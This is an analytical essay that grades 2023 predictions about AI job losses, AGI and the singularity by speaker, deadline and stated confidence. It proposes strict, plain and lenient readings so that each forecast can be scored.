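Elon Musk made the most sweeping prediction. "There will come a point where no job is needed", he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on stage at Lancaster House in London on 2 November 2023, after the government's AI Safety Summit (Henshall, 2023, in Time). Just before that, he admitted that it was hard to say exactly when this would happen (Fortune, 2023). He said people could still have a job if they wanted one for personal satisfaction, but no job would be needed because AI would be able to do "everything", a remark that appears in the headline of Chloe Taylor's *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (2023).

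Another headline, The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), makes Musk's "no job is needed" sound like universal unemployment. But the future he described might have no official unemployment, because the official rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work. Confirming that his "point" had arrived would therefore require a different measure.

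### Predictions that there would be enough work

Some of the people who expected AI to take jobs also expected plenty to remain. Krishna had said that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. In August 2023 he argued that the working-age population was flat or falling in developed countries, so companies would have to get more done with fewer people or living standards would drop, and that AI was the only answer. IBM sells AI to businesses, so he had a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

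Altman made a similar case in June, a month before the Atlantic profile came out. Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that demographic trends pointed to a shortage of workers, and that for now AI was more likely to make workers "dramatically more efficient" than to replace them. He thought AI would move from ten-minute tasks to hour-long ones, while people still had to decide what to build and how the pieces fitted together, though he added that AI might eventually learn that too. Because "for now" and "eventually" set no dates, the prediction can't be proved wrong in any given year.

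The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was much firmer. He believes the usual argument that new technology always creates new work, but he made a different one in his March 2023 essay *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*. Prices have fallen in the parts of the economy where technology spreads freely, such as electronics, and risen in heavily regulated ones like health care, education and housing. The regulated sectors therefore make up a growing share of all spending. Andreessen concluded that AI can't raise unemployment across the whole economy because regulation keeps it from replacing people in those sectors.

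This is a stronger claim than "AI will create new jobs", because it is supposed to hold even if AI is better than people at the work. But it depends heavily on the rules staying in place and on the protected sectors employing enough people to absorb everyone who loses a job elsewhere. Office administration, where Goldman Sachs found the highest exposure, exists in every industry, and tasks such as answering email require no licence. Because Andreessen set no end date, his prediction can never be finally confirmed, though it could fail in any year.

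Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told journalists in June 2023 that AI would not permanently destroy jobs. The word "permanently" makes this claim very hard to test, because he could still be right after ten years of high unemployment if jobs later came back.

Goldman Sachs supplied the most alarming number of 2023, but its economists also belong in this group, at least on timing, because their timetable was one of the slower ones. Hatzius told CNN in early 2024 that AI would "destroy employment in some areas", but, as Confino reported, he expected most of the resulting growth at the end of the 2020s or the start of the 2030s. Goldman didn't expect AI to show up in US GDP before 2027.

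### Very few people put a date on mass unemployment

None of these speakers or organisations predicted mass unemployment by a particular year. Mostaque's remark about India came closest, but it concerned only some workers in one occupation. The forecasting questions about whether US unemployment would pass 10% before 2030 or 2031 had a threshold and a deadline, but writing such a question does not amount to predicting that it will.

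The speakers also sounded surest when they were least specific. Altman said "definitely" without saying how many jobs or when, while Krishna, who gave a percentage and a five-year period, said he "could easily see" it. None of them gave a probability. The table lists each claim with the date it was made or published. Where a speaker gave a range of time, the table uses the end of that range.

| Claim | Event | Deadline | Stated confidence | What is missing |
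|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, March 2023 | AI could do work equal to 300 million full-time jobs | None | "Could", if AI delivers on its promise | A date, and any forecast of jobs lost |
| Hatzius and colleagues, March 2023 | AI replaces 7% of US employment | Ten years from the point when about half of businesses use it | "For illustration" | A calendar date |
| Eloundou and colleagues, March 2023 | AI could affect at least half the tasks of 19% of US workers | None | "Could" | A date, and any forecast of jobs lost |
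| Andreessen, March 2023 | AI does not raise overall unemployment | None | "Won't" | An end date |
| World Economic Forum, April 2023 | Net loss of 14 million jobs out of 673 million | 2027 | Employers "expect" it | AI's share of the loss |
| Krishna (IBM), May 2023 | AI and automation replace 30% of about 26,000 roles | May 2028 | "Could easily see" | Whether unfilled vacancies count |
| BT, May 2023 | Workforce falls from 130,000 to between 75,000 and 90,000 | March 2030 | Company plan | A firm number for AI's part |
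| LeCun, June 2023 | AI does not permanently destroy jobs | None | Flat statement | How long "permanently" is |
| Mostaque, by July 2023 | No programmers, later "traditional" coders only | July 2028 at the latest | Flat statement | Who counts as a traditional coder |
| Mostaque, July 2023 | India's outsourced coders up to level three are "gone" | July 2025 | "Will" | What "gone" means, and how many people |
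| Altman, July 2023 | Jobs "go away" | None | "Definitely" | A number, a date, and whether new jobs offset the losses |
| Krishna, by August 2023 | AI creates more jobs than it eliminates | None | Flat statement | A date, and a way to count the jobs AI creates |
| Musk, November 2023 | "No job is needed" | None | "Will" | A date, and a test for "needed" |

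## What was predicted about AGI and the singularity, and in what words

People who predicted AGI in 2023 gave dates far more readily than people who predicted job losses, but they defined the event less carefully. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, while two other forecasters gave it less than 1% by 2043. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because Legg meant a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people typically do, and the other two meant machines that do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour.

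### The AI companies

The computation used to train the largest AI models was growing about tenfold a year, and the founders of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had found that models improve predictably with more computation. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, extended the trend and concluded that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within ten years. The company called this "transformative AI" and thought its impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions.

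The forecast is full of words like "possibly" and "perhaps". Later in the post, Anthropic conceded that the whole picture might be wrong, but added that "we tend to think it's more likely than not", which puts the probability above 50%. (The quote could also mean that the picture is probably wrong, but the rest of the post rules this out.) The picture also included the automation of most or all knowledge work "in the not-too-distant future", so it is unclear how much of the confidence applies to the ten-year deadline. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, still used the phrase "perhaps in the coming decade" when he addressed a US Senate forum on 6 December.

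Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May that he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", and said "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Journalists reporting the remark supplied their own definitions of AGI, which differed. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, described AGI as a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human and is aware of what it says and does. The Independent described it as systems that think in "similar but superior ways to humans". The two articles would therefore have given readers different impressions of whether Hassabis expected machines to match people or surpass them.

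OpenAI made two dated statements in 2023, six weeks apart. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May, Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and get as much work done as one of the biggest companies of 2023.

The post defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but the sentence that gives the date uses neither term. Beating experts in most domains also sounds closer to AGI as OpenAI understood it. The company's founding charter framed AGI in terms of doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A reader could fairly record the May statement as a claim about either AGI or superintelligence.

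The second statement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), was clearer. It announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Superintelligence seemed far off, the company wrote, but "we believe it could arrive this decade". OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. Since May, the predicted event had become harder to achieve, and the deadline had moved from 2033 to the end of 2029, or of 2030 if the decade is counted from 2021.

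OpenAI also gave the new team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. This was a research goal, not a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI listed as a contributor to the post, tweeted the same day that there was "a good chance superintelligence arrives this decade". The newsletter AI Authority reproduced the tweet. "A good chance" is much stronger than "could", so the tweet needs its own entry under Aschenbrenner's name.

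Dario Amodei defined what he was predicting more carefully than the other executives did. In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed "like a generally well educated human", even to someone who talked to it for an hour, could be two or three years away, which gives a deadline of August 2026. This was on the condition that neither the industry nor governments slowed development for safety reasons.

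Amodei said such a model might not be able to take over most AI research, seriously change the economy or threaten humanity's existence. He said those thresholds might come at various times afterwards, although earlier in the interview he had suspected they would all come within a few years. Patel asked why a machine that could pass for an educated person wouldn't replace one. Amodei replied that research depends on the best thousand or so experts, who might gain little from a colleague of average ability, and that companies take a long time to fit new tools into their work. When he later mentioned odds of "50-50", he was talking about dangerous misuse.

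Legg used "AGI" to mean a machine that can do the kinds of thinking most people can, and perhaps more. In Patel's October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he explained how he would recognise one. It would first have to reach human performance on a very broad set of tests. People would then deliberately look for anything that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would conclude that AGI had probably arrived.

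He put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. He joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, which suggests he meant by the end of 2028.

Legg's even-odds date for human-level AGI had slipped by only about a year in twelve years. Patel read out a 2011 blog post in which Legg gave a log-normal distribution for its arrival, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. A log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates, so the mode (the most likely year) comes before the mean (the average), and the median (the year with even odds) falls between them. Counted from 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean is 17. The median is the cube root of mean × mean × mode, and ∛(17 × 17 × 14) is about 15.9 years, or roughly 2027.

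Legg later split AGI into two levels. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives a 50% chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which could also perform exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. Minimal AGI is close to his 2023 definition of AGI, so he seems to have clarified his prediction rather than retreated from it.

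### Commentators with deadlines of a few years

David Shapiro, who makes YouTube videos about AI, gave one of the earliest deadlines of all. He predicted AGI by September 2024.

Elon Musk made his three-year prediction in an on-stage interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin. Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), is dated 30 November. According to the Western Standard, Musk was answering a question about AGI. He said that a trained model is basically a file full of numbers, "and that's our digital god", and that it was coming "pretty fast". He then said that AI was less than three years from being able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics, or invent new technology. Because he joined these with "or", one of them might be enough to fulfil the prediction.

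The U.Today article *Elon Musk's astounding AI prediction for next three years shocks community* reported that Musk expected AGI "smarter than the smartest human at anything" in less than three years, but left out his caveat about AI not quite being smarter than all humans.

The entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that within three years "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant". *2023 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's list, gives the deadline as November 2026. Chen gave no probability and didn't define "god", but it would count against the prediction if most people were alive then and had no such servant.

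Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had since left the company, proposed a test in which an AI would get $100,000 and three months to research a market, invent a product, produce blueprints, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price, sell the product by dropshipping and collect the revenue. He thought it "quite likely" that within five years AI could do "the majority of those tasks autonomously". He called such a system "artificial capable intelligence", a label that avoids the argument over what counts as general. But he predicted only that AI would manage most of the steps, so his forecast could come true without an AI ever starting a working business.

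Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also avoided the term AGI. He instead described "GPT-2030", a hypothetical model with the abilities he expected large language models to have in 2030, including superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics. For mathematics, he imagined a contest in which the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego, are given five theorem statements picked at random from the Electronic Journal of Combinatorics. He put a 50% chance on GPT-2030 solving a larger share of the problems than the median faculty member and taking less than the median time.

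This is among the most precise AI forecasts from 2023, but it would be hard to test because a mathematics department would have to agree to sit a timed exam.

Other people on Taylor's list predicted much bigger changes in far fewer words. Roko Mijic, a writer in the same online circles, expected AI to "completely outperform humans on all tasks" in about ten years. Someone called Tammy said there were between zero and five years left, and complained that people heard this as five. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked who could still imagine a child born that day going to college 17 years later. He didn't say what would prevent it, so the end of colleges would fit his words as well as the end of humanity.

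### The Metaculus question about "weak AGI"

When people quoted Metaculus on AGI in 2023, they often meant a question that a user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had opened on 18 January 2020. "Weakly general" has a precise meaning there. One AI system must be able to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could do easily:

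- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't reliably tell from a person in a typed conversation.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine knows what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big".
- Reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
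- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". According to the copy of the rules in Andy Matuschak's notes, it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. Four specialised programs joined together would therefore not qualify as general.

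*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post from May, judged the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. Judges can change their questions to exploit any weakness they find, while an exam's questions are fixed. Two of the other criteria also limit how the system is trained. A company that trains a model on much of the web may struggle to show that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams.

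None of the four tests involves doing a job, so a system could pass them all and be no use to an employer. A system that could run a company might also fail because no one had trained it on Montezuma's Revenge. Headlines rarely included these details. Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported in July that the crowd's forecast was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than its forecast in early 2020.

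Metaculus forecasters were treating "weak AGI" as something still to come. A LessWrong member with the username "the gears to ascension" used the phrase more loosely, writing in 2023 that researchers "now" had "a weak AGI to apply to" their old ideas.

### A survey of 2,778 researchers

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2022. About 15% of those contacted took part.

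The survey used two definitions of human-level AI. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore work that inherently calls for a human, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

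| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Grace and colleagues got these dates by asking each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitting a smooth curve to each set, and averaging the curves. The 50% date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%. Respondents disagreed by many decades, but news stories tend to report this date as "experts expect AGI in 2047".

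The gap of 69 years is strange. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The one about occupations first made respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. (Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common answer, so quite a few AI researchers expected work like their own to outlast nearly everything else.)

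Respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues make that mistake when they describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that beat people at every task, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. The survey's date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight, so the exact year depends on how the question was asked.

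The same survey contains forecasts that are much easier to check. It collected about 250 estimates for each of 39 narrower tasks, asking when a leading lab would be able to get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028, and the same for writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new song. They expected mathematics to take far longer, reaching a 50% chance after 22 years for proving theorems that today's top journals would publish and after 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

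### The sceptics

The most detailed sceptical forecast came from a bioinformatician and a physicist, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), who entered an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Their essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and the forecast came out between the company's two statements about superintelligence, but he made clear that he wasn't speaking for OpenAI.

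Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting a very demanding event. By the start of 2043, AI would have to be in large-scale use and able to do almost all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. An AI as clever as any human that advised presidents and published important science would not count if it cost too much to run. They broke the event into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

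| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find good enough algorithms | 60% |
| AI can pick up skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Capable robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Regulators don't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| No war stops it | 70% |
| No pandemic stops it | 90% |
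| No depression stops it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The first five alone multiply to about 1.1%, so most of the scepticism is about technology and cost, and a peaceful, unregulated world would not raise the total much.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, much better algorithms would need less computing power, so costs could fall even if chips improved slowly. The commenter illustrated this with the sum of five random quantities, which has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average even though the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32.

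The forecasters replied that this was why they made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. Their arithmetic is sound, since the chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. But anyone who disagrees with their result has to be very confident about the individual steps. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%, and to reach 45% the ten steps would have to average 92% each. Few people would be comfortable writing 92% ten times, even if they thought 45% was reasonable overall.

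Other sceptics gave less detail. The writer Brian Chau thought AI progress was slowing or close to slowing, and put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%. He also said that economic forecasts should assume AI abilities "relatively close" to those of 2023, a claim that could be checked long before 2043. Asked when AI would eclipse humans at almost all tasks, Robin Hanson answered only "Centuries". In 2023 Rodney Brooks still stood by the dated predictions he had published in January 2018. He expected no robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

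Some doubters named specific tasks they thought AI would fail. Taylor said AI would probably not beat the video game The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time by 2033 if it had less than 100 hours of practice on Zelda games and no guides. A reader disagreed, and guessed that a serious effort by AI developers would have about a 25% chance of success within two years. Another reader listed things AI would not do without a breakthrough bigger than the transformer, the design behind models like GPT-4. The reader was 80% confident, for example, that AI would not invent new science roughly the way humans do without such a breakthrough. The predictions on this list have probabilities but no deadlines, and people would have to agree on what counts as a bigger breakthrough before scoring them.

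### How the three words got mixed up

The table puts the main claims in order of deadline, with the word that each speaker or organisation used for the event.

| Who | Word used | Deadline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | AGI | September 2024 | Flat statement |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2023 | Weakly general AI | January 2026 | Even odds |
| Amodei | "Generally well educated human" | August 2026 | "Could" |
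| Musk | "Digital god" | November 2026 | "I would say" |
| Chen | "A god as a servant" | November 2026 | Flat statement |
| Legg | AGI | End of 2028 | 50% |
| Suleyman | Artificial capable intelligence | December 2028 | "Quite likely" |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence | End of 2029 or 2030 | "Could" |
| Steinhardt | GPT-2030 | 2030 | 50% for the mathematics contest |
| Anthropic | Transformative AI | March 2033 | "Perhaps" |
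| Hassabis | AGI | May 2033 | "Could", "maybe" |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Superintelligence | May 2033 | "Conceivable" |
| Chau | AGI | 2043 | Under 5% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Transformative AGI | 2043 | 0.4% |
| Grace and colleagues | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 50% |
| Hanson | AGI | Centuries | Flat statement |

OpenAI's language about superintelligence changed quickly in 2023. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) found only two mentions of the word on the company's blog since 2015, both from that year. In February Altman treated superintelligence as a long-term matter, but by May he and his co-founders thought it was time to start planning for it.

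Reporters sometimes confused superintelligence with AGI. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) described superintelligence as "also known as artificial general intelligence", two days after OpenAI had defined it as far beyond AGI. It also called superintelligence "achievable" within ten years, where OpenAI had said "conceivable". *AISN #14*, a July newsletter on AI safety, distinguished the two terms and suggested that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

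The word "singularity" doesn't appear in the table. In 2023, people mostly used it when commenting on AGI. Bove, for example, mentioned experts who said that AGI "could represent a technological singularity", which makes the arrival of a machine and a runaway change in the world sound like one event. The lawyer Ralph Losey was unusual in giving odds. When he reposted OpenAI's May statement as *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), he wrote that a "full-on Singularity event" was becoming more likely every day, and cited his own article, in which he put the chance at 5% to 10%.

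The researchers' survey came closest to asking about a singularity, which it called an intelligence explosion. It counted years from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, so the answers have no calendar dates. Respondents read an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent thought it about as likely to be right as wrong. But the median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence, rising to 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans, the medians were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty.

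Hassabis had adopted the word by May 2026, when he told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". But his forecast of four years or sooner was for AGI, not the singularity, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

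## Turning a vague statement into one that can be tested

In early May 2023, at the Web Summit conference in Rio de Janeiro, the news agency AFP asked Ben Goertzel whether AI threatened people's jobs. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, a research group he founded to build AGI. "You could probably obsolete maybe 80 percent of jobs that people do," he answered. He called this a guess and said it wouldn't require AGI. He said ChatGPT couldn't do it, but similar systems could, and those were "going to follow in the next few years". The interview appears in The Star's *Expert* (2023).

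The remark has a number and a rough deadline, which is more than most job predictions of 2023 had, but it can't be graded as it stands. An assessor has to decide how likely "could probably" is, what makes a job obsolete, and when the "next few years" end. Each decision can bias the result, and journalists were already changing the claim within days. The Star's headline attached "next few years" to the replacement of jobs, whereas Goertzel had attached it to the arrival of the systems. The title of the OECD's *AI Expert Predicts 80% Job Displacement in Coming Years* (2023) omits "could" and "probably". Al-Sibai, in *Strangely-Dressed Expert Warns That AI Could Replace 80% of Jobs Soon*, wrote that Goertzel had predicted AI "will" replace up to 80% of jobs in the next few years.

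### How likely is "could"?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the officer who wrote this, expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story.

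People can agree on a phrase without noticing that they disagree about its meaning. A 1951 US intelligence estimate that Sherman Kent helped to write called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed five fixed grades: 93% for "almost certain", 75% for "probable", 50% for "chances about even", 30% for "probably not" and 7% for "almost certainly not".

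His colleague David Wark then surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about such words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common answer. The table shows some of the analysts' answers.

| Word | Most common answer | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
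| Will | 100% | 91% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |

"Likely" looks much less precise in other research. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Beyth-Marom in which people's interpretations of the word ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. The two results are compatible, because a few unusual readers can widen the range even when most people roughly agree. An assessor can treat "likely" as about 70% without being very unfair to the speaker, but "could" has no comparable figure.

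Kent listed "could" as a synonym of "possible", a word he wanted to reserve for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. Used in that sense, a claim that something "could" happen is consistent with almost any outcome, since something can fail to happen and still have been possible. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". That statement can be true even if superintelligence doesn't arrive by then, so OpenAI shouldn't get much credit if it does.

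Kent noted that "could" can also describe an ability, as in "the Soviets could develop this radar". This sense matters for predictions about jobs because exposure estimates use it. Somebody could test those estimates by giving AI the tasks they cover.

Goertzel's "could" is of this second kind, and "probably" gives the odds. "Maybe" seems to apply to the 80%, which was a rough number. Lowering the probability for every hedge would be a mistake. Kent pointed out that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them reduces "we believe it likely" to about 56%, when the writer almost always means just "likely". Goertzel's remark therefore counts as a forecast of roughly 75%. A panel of independent readers would give a better figure than one assessor with a table, which is the idea behind inferred probabilities.

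Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy forecasters lose by using words instead of percentages. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category, as if the forecaster had used a phrase, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With only two categories, for example, 55% and 95% both become 75%.

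| Categories | Verbal equivalent | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | "We believe", "we judge" | 31% | 562% |
| Three | Low, moderate or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven, equal | Seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" | 2% | 40% |
| Seven, official 2015 version | The same idea, with narrower categories at the ends | 0.7% | 6% |

The figures for the top 2%, the "superforecasters", look enormous partly because their original errors were so small that any rounding multiplied them. The experiment is also weak evidence about AI predictions for 2030, because nobody in it forecast in words and the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed.

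But the small losses with seven categories suggest that most forecasters can use words without losing much, provided everyone agrees on what the words mean. People making predictions about AI in 2023 had no such agreement.

### Three readings of each event

Adding a percentage to a forecast doesn't make it testable if nobody can tell whether the event happened. Lehner and colleagues examined a forecast that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "backing down". After a negotiated settlement, each side could say that the other had backed down. People could similarly disagree about whether "mass unemployment", "AGI" or a "singularity" had occurred.

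We write a strict, a plain and a lenient reading of each event before looking up what happened. The order matters because hindsight can change how people interpret a prediction. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability when the event didn't occur and as a high one when it did. An assessor who already knows the outcome can similarly adjust the definition of the event to fit it.

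Anyone starting in December 2026 already knows a good deal about the outcome, so the next best thing is to borrow thresholds that other people set earlier. Two forecasting questions mentioned earlier, from Manifold and Metaculus, set the unemployment threshold at 10%. For the other two terms, the list of predictions that jessicata collected in 2025 has some usable material. Nikola Jurkovic wrote of AI that is better than humans at over 95% of current intellectual labour, and Andrew Critch required AGI to be cheaper than the person it replaces. Matthew Barnett did not expect the US economy to grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2029, so growth above 15% is a reasonable threshold for something extraordinary.

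| | Strict | Plain | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | US unemployment stays above 10% for six months, with AI the main cause | US unemployment rises at least two percentage points above its 2023 average, largely because of AI | AI causes measurable job losses in some occupations |
| AGI | AI can do over 95% of intellectual work better than people, for less than they cost | One general-purpose system can do roughly all kinds of cognitive work about as well as a competent worker, whatever it costs | One general-purpose system can pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation and match such people on a wide range of written tests |
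| Singularity | The plain reading comes true, and US output grows by more than 15% in a year | Machines smarter than people drive technology forward about ten times faster than before, a century's progress in a decade | AI measurably speeds up the development of better AI |

US unemployment averaged about 3.6% in 2023, so on the plain reading, mass unemployment begins at about 5.6%, two percentage points higher. Most people would call that a recession rather than mass unemployment. The threshold is deliberately low, so if unemployment stays below it, the prediction has failed by a wide margin. An assessor should also look at the share of adults in work.

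"Main cause" and "largely" both mean that AI accounts for more than half of the rise since 2023, according to economic studies that considered other explanations. At 10% unemployment, half of the rise would be 3.2 points, close to the three points the Manifold market's creator chose. The lenient reading also needs evidence, such as a comparison between workers in exposed occupations and similar workers elsewhere. A company's announcement that it is cutting jobs because of AI isn't enough, because it may have other reasons.

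For AGI, "roughly all" allows a few odd failures, but not failure at a whole kind of cognitive work that people can do. The lenient reading is close to the threshold Dario Amodei described in August 2023. For the singularity, only the strict reading requires economic growth. Governments publish growth figures, so that part is easy to check, but a burst of scientific progress might take years to affect them.

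Each prediction is scored on its plain reading. The other two readings show how much the verdict depends on the wording. If a speaker set their own threshold, as Shane Legg did for AGI, the prediction should be scored against that threshold instead.

The order of difficulty reverses for predictions that an event *won't* happen. Marc Andreessen's claim that AI won't cause unemployment is easiest to satisfy if "unemployment" means a 10% rate for six months, and hardest if a few shrinking occupations are enough to refute it. The same column has to apply to his claim and the alarmists'. Otherwise, if AI destroyed some translators' jobs while overall unemployment stayed at 4%, an assessor could declare both claims right, or both wrong, by switching columns.

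Goertzel's remark needs its own three readings. The strict reading is that AI can take over every duty of 80% of jobs, including physical duties. The plain reading is that AI can do so much of the work in about 80% of jobs that an employer could manage without the people who hold them. The lenient reading covers only office work, since he added that "pretty much every job involving paperwork" should be automatable. None of these readings requires anyone to have been dismissed, and one that did would test the headlines rather than his remark.

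### When "the next few years" end

Wark also asked what "next few years" means. Of those who answered, 34% chose two to five years, 30% chose two to four, and 19% chose two to three. Using the upper limit of five years gives Goertzel until May 2028. This follows Jessica Taylor's practice of using the end of a range, and it avoids marking people wrong for missing a deadline they never set by a year. A sceptic's claim that AI won't do something in the next few years should cover the same five years, even though the longer period makes the claim more likely to turn out false.

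Metaculus has a different rule for dating events that have occurred. If a question asks when something will happen and only a month is given, the site uses the middle of that month, so a fall in unemployment first reported for January counts as 15 January. This is sensible for dating events, but using it to set deadlines would turn "two to five years" into three and a half, and a forecaster would be marked wrong if the event happened late in the fourth year.

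"Soon" is harder to date. If the speaker gave a number elsewhere in the same conversation, the assessor can use it. Goertzel, for example, told AFP that human-level AI was "years rather than decades" away. Most listeners would probably take that to mean less than ten years, which gives a deadline of May 2033, though somebody could stretch it to nearly twenty. If the verdict depends on which date is used, the claim should stay "not yet due" until the later one.

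Sometimes an assessor should not add a date to a prediction that lacks one. Elon Musk, for example, predicted a "point" when no job is needed but didn't say when it would come. Lehner and colleagues added time periods to forecasts that lacked them, but they then asked readers what probability the document implied *for that period*. Without this second step, adding the date 2030 would turn Musk's certainty about some unspecified future into certainty about 2030. His claim is too vague to settle, as is any claim that something will happen "eventually".

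### The letter and the spirit of a test

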